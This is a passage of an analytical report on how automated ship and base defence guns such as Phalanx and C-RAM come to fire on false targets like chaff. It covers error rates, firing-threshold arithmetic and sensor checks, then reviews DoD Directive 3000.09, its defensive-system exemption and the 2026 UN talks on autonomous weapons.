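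A related error appeared in tests of the defences of the amphibious assault ship USS America. A receiver that detects enemy radars kept reporting a target's transmitter as active after the target had been destroyed. According to DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense*, these false detections contributed to the ship's defence system engaging the same target again. A year later, DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense (LHA(6))* still listed the fault as unresolved. Neither report gives the number of times it happened. USS El Paso's gun may have made a similar mistake with a falling drone in 1989.

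DOT&E also criticised the Navy's reluctance to run tests it expected to go badly. The Navy had postponed one missile-firing exercise from early fiscal year 2015 to April 2016 because it feared poor results. If a navy tests mainly when it expects success, its error rate may be too low even if measured accurately.

### Army figures for the land-based Phalanx

The US Army has used the land-based Phalanx in Iraq since 2005, as part of a system called C-RAM (Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar). Sensors around a base detect an incoming round, and the system warns people to take cover and can direct the gun to shoot the round down. DOT&E's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)* calls the system very effective at reducing casualties but gives no error figures.

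*Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* (Rider, 2008) reports 100 successful intercepts between March 2006 and late March 2008, and more than 1,500 warnings since July 2005. That is about one intercept for every 15 warnings, but this ratio is not a success rate, because most of the protected bases had no gun. *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives* (Bloodsworth, 2009) lists 15 bases with the warning system, only three of which could also intercept.

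These totals omit false warnings, bursts that missed and bursts fired at nothing. Later totals from KBR, a contractor that supports the system, omit them too. KBR claims more than 6,600 warnings and more than 300 intercepts. It counts warnings given "during rocket and mortar attacks", which would exclude any given when there was no attack.

The Army probably has the data to calculate a false-warning rate, but the data are secret. Bloodsworth, who headed the test branch of the C-RAM programme office, described a team that worked around the clock to analyse every event, including failures.

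Rider also quoted the programme's director, who said that the system had automatically aborted some possible engagements to protect friendly aircraft from the gun's rounds. Bloodsworth's diagram of the system shows the command computer sending the gun aircraft tracks as well as permission to fire. Naval Phalanx guns did not have this information in 1991. The precaution may also have let some incoming rounds through, but Rider does not say how many engagements were aborted.

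### Measured false-target rates

DOT&E has published much more specific figures for the Army's AN/TPQ-53, or Q-53, a truck-mounted radar that tracks shells, rockets and mortar rounds back to the weapon that fired them. Air defence units also connect it to C-RAM. The trade site Army Recognition lists it in *US Army C-RAM proves counter-drone role against Iranian drone attack* as one of two radars that supply the land-based Phalanx with targets.

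In the Army's tests, a false target is a kind of false track in which the radar reports that a weapon is firing when none is. The radar may have mistaken an aircraft for a projectile, or there may have been no known object in the air. The table gives the number of false targets per 12 hours of radar transmission, and the Army's limit was one. The figures come from DOT&E's *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar System* for 2014 and, for the second test, its *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015).

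| Radar mode | 2014 | 2015 | 2015, near an airfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree sector, normal | 20 | 0.7 | 6 |
| 90-degree sector, short range | 32 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Full circle | 7 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the normal mode, the error rate fell almost thirtyfold within about a year, after the contractor changed the software. Near an airfield, it was again well above the limit. An error rate therefore applies only to the software version, mode and place for which it was measured. A rate that a navy measured for Phalanx in open sea would likewise be unreliable for a gun near a coast or among other warships.

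Even the zero in the last column is weaker evidence than it appears, because the radar transmitted in that mode near the airfield for only 11 hours. DOT&E calculated an 80 per cent probability that the true rate was below 0.9 per 12 hours. A more cautious standard calculation puts the limit at about 1.8, which would make it unclear whether the radar met the requirement. The cause of the errors near the airfield is also uncertain. In its full report, DOT&E found too little data to link them to aircraft activity, but in its annual summary, *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar*, it called a link likely.

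The soldiers operating the radar could not tell false targets from real ones when the radar reported both the same way, so their confirmation alone would be a poor safeguard against firing at a false target.

The same tests also show how a measure to avoid false alarms can cause missed attacks. When several mortars fired together, the radar often failed to report the attack. DOT&E suggested that the radar had registered several rounds as one larger object, such as an aircraft, and so had not declared a threat.

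A high score on one kind of target can also be misleading. The radar correctly identified every mortar round that was fired singly, but it was programmed to label any projectile a mortar round unless evidence indicated otherwise, and it often mislabelled rockets and artillery shells as mortar rounds. A gun that classified every track as a missile would likewise identify every missile correctly, but it would misidentify everything else.

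The Army planned to double the permitted rate to one false target every six hours. At that limit, a radar that transmitted all day could report four attacks a day that never happened. People may accept that many if they only have to take cover, but four a day would be far too many for a gun that fired on every report.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Calculating how often Phalanx fires on chaff requires dividing the number of times it has done so by the number of times chaff has opened within reach of a Phalanx in automatic mode. No public source gives the second number. NavWeaps reports that manufacturers had built about 900 Phalanx systems by February 2007, but that figure is a poor substitute because a gun switched off in port cannot fire on chaff.

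If the burst from USS Jarrett in 1991 was the only time a Phalanx ever fired on chaff, the rate would be 1 per cent if guns in automatic mode had met chaff 100 times, and 0.01 per cent if they had met it 10,000 times. Even if the number of encounters were known exactly, the rate would be very uncertain, because a single event is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 events over the same number of encounters (a 95 per cent interval). For 500 encounters, that means a rate between 0.005 and 1.1 per cent.

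The number of false engagements is just as uncertain, because the public may never hear about a gun that fires on chaff over empty sea and hits nobody. Serious accidents are much more likely to become public, so a list of known cases also overstates how often a false engagement does harm.

The known cases are still useful, even though others are missing from the record. One confirmed burst is enough to show that a gun can fire on chaff, and a detailed account can reveal the cause. But a captain can't use these cases to estimate the risk on a particular day.

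### The share of passing tracks that are missiles

A navy that knew its gun's error rate would also need to know the base rate, the share of all tracks that are missiles. For example, in tests of the Q-53 radar, the Army fired 1,542 projectiles during 500 hours of radar operation, or about 37 every 12 hours. If the radar detected 85 per cent of them, it made about 31 correct reports and 0.7 false ones every 12 hours in its normal mode. At a quiet base where one round arrives every ten days, the same radar with the same error rate would make 14 false reports for each round that arrived, and it might miss the round.

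The calculation for a gun is similar. Let b be the base rate, d the share of missiles that pass the engagement criteria, and f the share of other objects that pass, called the false-positive rate. The probability that a track which has passed is really a missile is

p = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Nobody has published d or f for Phalanx, so the following illustration assumes that 99 per cent of missiles and 1 per cent of everything else pass.

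| | One track in 1,000 is a missile | One track in 10 is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks examined | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Missiles that pass | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Other objects that pass | 999 of 99,900 | 9 of 900 |
| Share of passing tracks that are missiles | 9% | 92% |

The gun and its criteria are the same in both columns. When missiles are rare, ten out of eleven tracks that meet the criteria are harmless, even though the test is right 99 per cent of the time. During a real attack, nearly all the tracks that meet the criteria are missiles.

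Better detection would hardly help in the quiet case. If the system identified every missile as a threat, instead of 99 per cent of them, missiles would still make up only 9 per cent of the tracks it identified as threats. To raise this share to 92 per cent, designers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent, or one harmless track in 11,000. A crew can raise it more easily by switching the gun to automatic only when an attack is likely, but they have to recognise the attack in time, which USS Stark's crew failed to do.

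### How likely a threat must be before firing

Firing can be justified even when the chance of a missile is only 9 per cent, because a missile can kill dozens of people, while a burst into empty sky wastes only ammunition. The decision depends on the loss from a false engagement, F, and the loss from a missed threat, M, measured on the same scale.

Let p be the probability that the track is a threat. If the gun fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × M. Firing has the lower expected cost when

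p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed missile does 100 times as much harm as a false engagement over open sea, then F is 1, M is 100, and the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If a friendly ship lies behind the target and F rises to 20, the threshold becomes 20/120, or about 17 per cent. A track with a 9 per cent chance of being a missile therefore justifies firing only in the first situation, while a track with a 92 per cent chance justifies it in both.

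A gun that fires only on tracks right at the 1 per cent threshold would be wrong 99 times out of 100 while still following the rule correctly. A high share of false engagements therefore does not prove that a crew has set its gun badly. The harm that each false engagement could have caused matters more.

The same formula applies to the land-based system. The costs in this table are again invented.

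| Decision | F | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on a possible missile over open sea | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Fire with a friendly ship behind the target | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Sound the alarm for a possible mortar round | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Fire on that round with a friendly aircraft in the way | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

A base can sensibly sound the alarm on evidence far too weak to justify firing. According to the U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, a human operator certifies the target, which allows the system to require stronger evidence for firing than for sounding the alarm. The last row suggests why the system aborts an engagement when an aircraft is in danger. Most mortar rounds do limited damage, so hardly any level of confidence would justify risking the aircraft.

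The formula assumes that firing always stops a real missile. If firing works only half the time, it saves half of M on average. The threshold over open sea then rises from 1 to 2 per cent, which makes little practical difference.

The correction is larger when a friendly ship is behind the target. Rounds that miss a real missile endanger that ship as much as rounds fired at chaff do, so firing causes the harm F whether or not the threat is real. Firing is then worthwhile only if p × M exceeds F, which gives a threshold of 20 per cent for a gun that always stops the missile and 40 per cent for one that stops it half the time. Chaff raises the threshold further if it has a good chance of diverting the missile, because holding fire is then less dangerous.

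Choosing F and M is harder. F is an expected loss, so it depends on both how likely the rounds are to hit someone and how much harm they would do. Missouri was two to three miles from Jarrett and suffered little more than dents, so a value of 20 may be too high at that distance. At half a mile, the rounds would still be fast enough to kill, so 20 may be too low.

The two costs can also fall on different people. A captain who fires protects his own crew but may endanger another ship's. If he gives less weight to harm aboard the other ship, he will set a lower threshold for firing than an admiral responsible for both ships would. The formula doesn't determine how to weigh one crew's risk against another's, but the weighting can change the threshold greatly. At M = 100, raising F from 1 to 20 makes the threshold about 17 times as high.

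A calculation for a single track omits the effect of repeated false alarms on whether a system stays in use. According to DOT&E, the Army stopped using a new missile-warning system on aircraft in the Central Command area in fiscal year 2005 because of concern about its false alarms, and allowed it back only after further training. A low threshold that makes sense for each alarm can still leave a crew less protected if repeated false alarms lead them to switch the system off.

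### How one alarm links the errors

The base-rate example treats each track as an independent case with the same false-positive rate, but errors often cluster. During the 2015 test, one Q-53 in short-range mode reported 23 false targets in 1.8 hours, when that mode's average rate would produce about one. Independent errors would practically never produce such a cluster, so it must have had a common cause. DOT&E noted similar episodes in earlier tests.

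At sea, a missile alarm can lead crews both to switch their guns to automatic mode and to launch chaff, whether or not a missile exists. The guns can then fire automatically just when there are the most objects around that they might mistake for a missile.

Suppose a ship's gun is in automatic mode for 1 per cent of the year, and chaff is in the air nearby for 0.1 per cent of the year, or just under nine hours. If the two were unrelated, they would overlap for about five minutes a year. If both happen only because of alarms, they could overlap for the full nine hours, or 100 times as long, and multiplying the two percentages would badly underestimate the danger. The number of possible errors also rises quickly with the number of ships. Each gun can fire on any other ship's chaff, so there are two possible combinations with two ships and twelve with four.

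An alarm also changes the false-positive rate, because that rate is an average over many kinds of object. Suppose, in another invented example, that ten of 1,000 harmless tracks on ordinary days are chaff clouds. Five of the chaff clouds pass the test, and so do five of the other 990 tracks. The overall rate is 1 per cent, as in the earlier example, but the rate for chaff is 50 per cent.

Suppose that an alarm sounds and the gun has ten tracks, one of which is a missile and nine of which are chaff. The missile and an expected 4.5 chaff clouds would pass, so a passing track would be the missile about 18 per cent of the time. A crew that relied on the overall average would expect 92 per cent. If half of all such alarms are false, with no missile present, the figure falls to about 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance would still justify firing over open sea, but not with a friendly ship behind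 the target. A friendly ship is likely to be there, because chaff usually opens near the ship that launched it.

Any engagement prompted by a false alarm is a false engagement, however accurate the gun. This may have happened on Jarrett, if its burst came during the afternoon's false alarm.

The land-based system has a similar weakness. According to NavWeaps, a single detection turns on the warning lights, authorises the gun to fire and sends a drone after whoever launched the round. One false track could trigger all three responses by mistake, unless the operator or another check stopped them. An observer might then take them for three separate signs of an attack.

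Connecting radars in a network can spread a false alarm from one base to others. *Army Awards PD C-RAM for Lifesaving Efforts in Iraq* (Walker, 2010) reports that the Army connected more than 40 sensors across several bases, so that a radar at one base could warn another base whose own radars had missed an attack. If the network accepted every report, ten radars that each produced one false target per 12 hours would together produce 20 a day. Requiring two radars to agree would remove many of these, but it would also discard attacks that only one radar had detected, which the network was meant to catch.

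A successful intercept can also cause new errors. In tests of USS America's defences, one defensive missile exploded on debris before it reached its target, and DOT&E warned that hot debris from earlier intercepts could mislead the heat-seeking guidance of another type of missile. Testing each weapon alone would not reveal such faults, so DOT&E wanted tests to establish that a destroyer's other defensive weapons do not make SeaRAM less effective.

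To get a useful estimate of how often a weapon fires on chaff, a navy would likewise have to reproduce the conditions of an alarm. One ship could launch chaff while a second tracked it with an unloaded gun in automatic mode, and observers could record how often the computer ordered the gun to fire. The crews would have to repeat this many times, because even if the computer never gave the order in 300 launches, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

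## How engagement rules are set and what the cases imply for them

A captain can choose a Phalanx's mode and speed limits, within bounds that the designers fixed, but he cannot enter a firing threshold of 1 or 17 per cent. His superiors tell him in words when he may fire. The designers, the captain and his superiors therefore all help decide, at different times, whether the gun will fire on a cloud of chaff. In some of the accidents, one person's sensible rule affected the weapon in a way that nobody intended.

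### Who sets the rules

| Layer | Who sets it, and when | Example | Case in which it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria in software | Designers, usually years before | The track must be approaching | Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile also fitted a descending Tornado |
| Settings chosen aboard | Captain and crew, hours or minutes before | Mode, speed limits, an order to hold fire | USS Stark's gun was on standby |
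| Rules of engagement | Fleet or regional commander, days or weeks before | Fire only on aircraft that show hostile intent | Patriot crews could fire in self-defence |
| National policy | Government, every few years | Human judgment over the use of force | Applies to all US weapons of this kind |

Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when, and against whom, a unit may fire. They refer to things like hostile intent, which a gun's radar cannot measure, so the crew has to approximate them with the gun's settings. Stark's captain, who had orders to spare Iraqi aircraft unless they showed hostile intent, said he normally kept the gun in manual mode, which made the ship's defence depend on an operator. A high minimum target speed would also have spared passing jets, but the gun would then have ignored slower missiles.

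The layers also change at different speeds. A crew can switch modes in a second, a commander may need hours to issue new rules, and the software change that cut false targets on the Army's Q-53 radar took about a year. A chaff cloud lasts for minutes, so a commander can't write a rule for each one. Commanders can order in advance that every ship announce its chaff launches, and tell captains what to do with their guns when they hear an announcement.

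Public descriptions of Phalanx cover its modes, adjustable speed limits and manual override, but are much less clear about sectors, the directions in which the gun may fire. Some limit must exist, because the gun must not fire into its own ship's superstructure. There is no public information on whether the crew can also close a sector because a friendly ship is in it.

### Coordinating guns and decoys

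The original Phalanx worked alone. *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (National Research Council, 2001) reports that by 2001 the Navy had integrated it into some versions of the Aegis combat system and into the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), which connects the sensors and weapons of ships without Aegis. According to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a training text for sailors, the SSDS sensors are search radars, identification friend or foe (IFF) and the electronic warfare system, and the weapons include Phalanx, the Mk 36 decoy launcher and the Rolling Airframe Missile (RAM), a short-range defensive missile.

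SSDS merges detections from different sensors into one composite track, ranks the threats and assigns weapons to them. A crew can use it to recommend when to engage and with what. In automatic mode, it does not wait for an operator before firing weapons, transmitting jamming, launching chaff or another decoy, or combining these. According to the training text, this coordination of hard kill and soft kill is the system's main advantage.

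Suppose the sensors detect a missile 15 km away, flying at 310 m/s. It will reach the ship in 48 seconds. SSDS could launch chaff at once, so that the cloud has time to form. The National Research Council puts the far end of RAM's best range at 5 km. RAM takes about ten seconds to fly that far, so to intercept the missile there, it has to launch when the missile is about 8 km away. If RAM misses, the missile comes within 3,600 m of the ship four and a half seconds later, and the gun can engage. A crew that ordered each step separately would have to make three decisions in 37 seconds for a single missile.

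A computer that orders both chaff launches and gunfire could also help keep the gun from firing on the chaff. It has the time and direction of each launch, so it could mark where a strong, slow echo is about to appear. This is only a possible use of SSDS, because the training text does not describe such a mark.

It also does not describe ships exchanging decoy reports. USS Jarrett fired on chaff launched by USS Missouri, and a computer aboard Jarrett that coordinated only Jarrett's own gun and launchers would have had no record of that launch.

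Automatic decoy launches create a risk in a group of ships, because each one gives every neighbouring gun a possible false target. When those guns are in automatic mode, a ship that cannot warn its neighbours at once needs stronger evidence of a threat before it launches.

Connecting the sensors can pass one sensor's error on to the weapons, and it does not make any of the sensors more accurate. In the tests of USS America, false detections by one receiver contributed to the ship's defence system engaging a target that was already destroyed.

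### Four checks on one track

A frigate and a destroyer are 4,500 m apart. After a missile alarm, the destroyer launches chaff. The frigate's gun is in automatic mode, and its radar forms a track near the destroyer that appears to approach at 310 m/s. The track could be a missile that has flown past the destroyer, or several chaff clouds that the computer has joined together.

If it is a missile, it will come within 3,600 m, where the gun normally engages, in about three seconds. The frigate can delay its first shot by another five and a half seconds before the gun starts to lose effective range, so there are about eight seconds for all the checks together. The National Research Council rates the gun's effectiveness as low once a target is within 500 m. The missile takes only 3.2 seconds to fly from 1,490 m, the gun's maximum effective range, to 500 m. At the highest rate of fire, 240 rounds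 can reach it in that time, and one second of delay beyond the first eight would lose almost a third of them.

The times in this table are estimates, since no navy has published any for these checks.

| Check | Error it prevents | Time it costs | How it could hold back fire at a real missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a ship reported a decoy launch here? | Firing on a neighbour's chaff | Almost none if the report is already in the computer, about eight seconds by radio | The missile may be flying through or beside the chaff |
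| Does the track slow down? | Firing on a canister or on drifting fibres | About one second with the tracking radar | A missile that turns also appears to slow down |
| Does a second sensor agree? | Firing on a false track from one radar | None if the sensor already has the track, two or three seconds if an operator has to look at the camera | The second sensor may not detect the missile in time |
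| Is a friendly ship in the line of fire? | Hitting a ship behind the target | Almost none if the computer has the ship's position | The missile may come from the direction of that ship |

A decoy report is useful only if it arrives before the track appears, so an automatic message is better than a voice call. The report also becomes less accurate as the chaff cloud drifts. If the crew knows the wind only to within 5 m/s, then after two minutes the cloud could be 600 m to either side of its predicted position, an arc of about 15 degrees from 4,500 m away. Forbidding fire across that arc would leave a wide gap in the defence, and missiles are especially likely to come through it because the chaff attracts them. Having the report raise the amount of evidence required to fire is therefore safer than having it forbid firing, and the report should expire after a few minutes.

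Speed is a good way to recognise chaff, but rejecting every track that slows down would be dangerous, because a radar measures only the speed along its line of sight. If a missile flying at 310 m/s turns 30 degrees away from the frigate, its measured speed falls to 268 m/s, and a 60-degree turn would halve it. Drifting chaff approaches at perhaps a tenth of a missile's speed. Rejecting only tracks that lose more than half their speed would therefore exclude most chaff and hardly any missile still heading for the frigate. The rule would not help if the tracking beam moved from one chaff cloud to another.

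The most useful second sensor detects something chaff lacks, such as a hot engine, which an infrared camera can detect, or a radar transmitter. But the receivers that detect an enemy's radar are not reliable enough for a rule to require a detection from them before the weapon fires. On 25 February 1991, the ships off Kuwait reported detecting no enemy radar while a real Silkworm was flying at Missouri.

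Requiring two sensors to agree also means that more real missiles fail the check. If each sensor detects 90 per cent of missiles in time, and their failures are independent, both will detect only 81 per cent, so the share that fails rises from 10 to 19 per cent. False tracks become much rarer. If each sensor shows one in 1 case out of 100, both will do so in only 1 out of 10,000, again assuming independence. But if half of one sensor's false tracks also appear on the other, both are wrong in 1 case out of 200. Something similar probably happened in 2003, when two Patriot batteries reported the same non-existent missile.

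The line of fire matters even if the target is a real missile. A missile that flies straight at the frigate stays on nearly the same bearing, so if the destroyer is behind the missile at the start, waiting will not clear the line. The computer also has to allow for more than the destroyer's width because, according to the National Research Council, Phalanx deliberately spreads its rounds to make up for small aiming errors. A destroyer 150 m long, seen from the side at 4,500 m, fills about two degrees. Adding two degrees on each side for the spread and for errors in the destroyer's position makes the sector six degrees wide, or less than 2 per cent of the horizon. That is a small gap in one ship's defence, but an escort may well be in the direction from which its commander expects an attack.

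### Combining the results

If a track had to pass every check before the gun fired, too many missiles would get through. If each of the four checks wrongly rejected 5 per cent of missiles, and their errors were independent, together they would reject about 19 per cent. The frigate could instead use each result to revise the probability that the track is a missile, and compare that probability with a threshold that depends on what lies behind the target.

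The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 10 per cent, the figure reached earlier for a passing track when chaff is in the air and half of all alarms are false, is odds of 1 to 9. After each result,

new odds = old odds × (share of missiles that give the result ÷ share of chaff tracks that give it)

Suppose 95 per cent of missiles and 10 per cent of false tracks from chaff keep their speed when the tracking radar measures them. If the frigate's track keeps its speed, the odds that it is a missile become 1/9 × 95/10, or about 1.06 to 1, and the probability rises from 10 to 51 per cent. Suppose also that the camera shows a hot object for 80 per cent of missiles and 2 per cent of chaff tracks. The thresholds in this table are based on the invented losses used earlier, and are about 1 to 2 per cent over open sea and 20 to 40 per cent with a friendly ship behind the target.

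| Result so far | Probability of a missile | Open sea behind | Friendly ship behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Fire | Hold |
| Track keeps its speed | 51% | Fire | Fire |
| Track keeps its speed, camera shows a hot object | 98% | Fire | Fire |
| Track keeps its speed, camera shows nothing | 18% | Fire | Hold |
| Track slows to drifting speed | 0.6% | Hold | Hold |

The row without any result determines what the gun does if the checks are unfinished after eight seconds. The crew can work out this default before an attack, based on where the friendly ships are, and revise it as the ships move. Holding fire would be a hard choice, because the crew would be accepting a 10 per cent chance that a missile is about to hit the frigate.

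Real values could change several of these answers. Nobody has published such shares for Phalanx, and the calculation assumes that the camera and the radar fail independently. In rain or smoke the camera would miss many more missiles, so an empty picture should lower the probability much less.

Some of what these checks require already exists.

| Feature | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Adjustable speed limits and a manual override | Documented for Phalanx |
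| Infrared camera that an operator can watch | Documented for Phalanx Block 1B |
| Tracks that combine radar, IFF and receivers | Documented for SSDS |
| Gunfire, jamming and chaff ordered by one computer | Documented for SSDS |
| Engagements stopped to protect friendly aircraft | Documented for the land-based Phalanx |
| A neighbour's chaff marked for the gun's computer | None found, a proposal |
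| Fire held because a friendly ship is behind the target | None found for the naval gun, a proposal |
| Firing threshold that changes with the line of fire | None found, a proposal |

The land-based system is the best evidence that a line-of-fire check is practical, because a computer already stops that gun when its rounds would endanger an aircraft. A ship moves far more slowly than an aircraft, so it should be easier to avoid. The Navy may have added such a check to its own guns without saying so publicly.

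### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Phalanx in automatic mode meets this definition even when a sailor is watching. In manual mode it is closer to what the directive calls semi-autonomous, but a weapon that can operate both ways counts as autonomous.

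The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. For a CIWS, the judgment can consist largely of choosing the mode and settings before an attack. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must also follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

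Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator. After the first operational tests, the armed services must test later changes to make sure that safety features still work. They must also watch for changes in the surroundings that call for new tests. The Q-53 radar, for example, had a higher error rate near an airfield.

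The directive lists decoys among the causes of failure, next to jamming and "other enemy countermeasures", which suggests it means enemy decoys. Firing on a friend's chaff would still be an "unintended engagement", which the directive defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. But a navy could test its guns only against enemy decoys, believe it had followed the directive, and still not know whether they would fire on friendly chaff, as Jarrett's gun did.

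The directive calls for the services to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level, and it rules out reaching zero by never engaging. This is compatible with a threshold that weighs a false engagement against a missed threat, although the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

The requirements for displays and controls match the accidents more closely. Operators must be able to see which actions they must perform and which the system will perform by itself. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, the Patriot officer lacked this information when he ordered the launchers to ready and one of them fired.

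### The exemption for defensive systems

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or vehicle, or an occupied installation, against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. The targets must be equipment ("materiel"). Phalanx fits this exemption well, and Patriot's automatic mode probably does too.

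Exempt weapons still need testing, operator training and a legal review, and the Pentagon's rules must require officials to document why a weapon qualifies. For weapons that aren't exempt, the senior officials must also verify before development that the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". This is the closest the directive comes to a line-of-fire rule, so it bears on the gun cases, but a ship's gun can enter service without it. General safety rules may cover the same risk less directly.

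The definition of "operator-supervised" is also demanding if read literally, because the design must let operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". When Jarrett fired, the last round had probably left the barrel before the first one reached Missouri, so no operator could have used the damage as a warning. A navy could argue that dents are acceptable damage, or that being able to prevent a second burst is enough, but neither argument would be convincing if the ships had been half a mile apart.

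The 2023 text may soon change. It was the first major update since the 2012 original, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. President Trump's order of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update must account for rapid changes in AI and ensure that the systems "respect the chain of command", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story.

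The 90 days ended on 3 September. After UN talks early that month, Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian article that relays The Washington Post, reported that the Pentagon was still revising the directive. No replacement appears to be public, so it is not yet known whether the exemption will change.

Congress may add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and require that operators be able to intervene in an engagement or end it. Weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

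Those two provisions on records would address the largest gaps in the public evidence on Phalanx. A record of the track and the speed limits would have shown whether Jarrett's gun malfunctioned. Reports of near misses would include incidents in which guns fired on chaff and hit nobody, although they would not be enough to calculate a rate. The draft would become binding only if Congress passed it. It would rely on the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, to make sure weapons work as intended, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

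### The UN talks and the Red Cross

Countries have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

In early September 2026, diplomats in Geneva worked on draft rules for autonomous weapons. On the last day, according to Adevărul, the United States and Russia pressed for changes for about 15 hours. The delegates removed a requirement that the weapons work predictably and safely, and another that a person verify AI-identified military targets before an attack.

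A strict requirement of that kind would have been hard to meet with a CIWS in automatic mode, because an operator would have only seconds to verify each target. However, the draft concerned targets identified by AI, and many people would not call Phalanx's fixed tests of speed and heading AI. Negotiators could have protected such guns with a definition or a narrow exception and kept the rest of the requirement. The public accounts do not give defence against missiles as the reason for removing it.

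The treaty's members met again in November for a review conference, which ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating a binding treaty, but the conference did not agree to this. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

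The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument", a general word for an agreed text, and to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the Swiss diplomat who chaired the meeting said the work would help determine which weapons to ban and which to permit under regulation. None of these reports mentions a decision on defensive systems, so the experts will presumably have to decide whether a ship's gun should be banned or regulated.

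The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a binding text. It pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October in which 163 states called for an instrument. Anews reports that the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the development and use of all others.

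As Anews describes it, that position has no separate category for defence. A gun that shoots at missiles does not directly target people, so it would most likely be a weapon that states may keep under restrictions. It could be prohibited only if its behaviour counted as unpredictable. Surprise is a weak test of that. Jarrett's burst surprised everyone, but an engineer with the radar's data might have been able to explain or even predict it. A better test would be whether a navy can measure how often its gun fires on chaff and limit the gun's use accordingly.

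The approaches therefore treat a gun like Phalanx quite differently.

| Source of the rule | Treatment of a defensive gun |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Permitted, with testing and legal review but no senior review |
| Draft UN rules of September 2026 | No reported exception, and delegates removed the check by a person |
| UN mandate of November 2026 | Still open |
| Red Cross | Probably restricted, since it does not directly target people |

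### Whether to exempt them

The main argument for an exemption is that requiring a person to approve every shot would in effect put every CIWS in manual mode, which is too slow for some fast or multiple attacks. An incoming missile also has no crew, and there are usually few civilians near a warship at sea. The gun stays with its ship and fires only at things that come close. If negotiators refused any exemption, the navies that depend on these guns would have a strong reason to reject the agreement, and any one of their governments could block it.

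A weapon's defensive purpose does not determine the harm it does, which depends on what it hits. Yūgiri's gun was a defensive weapon when it shot down an A-6, and Patriot was defending troops when it killed three aviators. Requiring targets to be materiel does not prevent this, because an aircraft is equipment with people inside it. The exemption also assumes that an operator can stop the weapon, which is often false for a short burst at close range.

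Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for stronger rules, called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks of autonomous weapons. It noted that the directive does not make clear who decides whether a weapon needs senior review. It also cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through that review under the 2012 version. If that was still true later, exempting Phalanx made little practical difference, but outsiders had no way to check whether officials applied the exemption properly.

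An exemption can also expand, as in the 2023 directive, which extends its exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed ships and vehicles. The argument from time still applies to these weapons, but the argument from saving lives is much weaker. On the scale used for the firing threshold, suppose that losing a crewed ship to a missed threat counts as a harm of 100 and losing an uncrewed one as a harm of 5. The threshold over open sea then rises from 1 to about 17 per cent. If a crewed friendly ship is behind the target, and firing carries an expected harm of 20 as a result, firing would do more harm than good even if the missile were certainly real.

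Critics also fear that the exception will become the model for other weapons. American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A sailor who supervises an automatic gun already works this way, but the doctrine covers targeting in general, where there is often less need to act within seconds and civilians may be nearby. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

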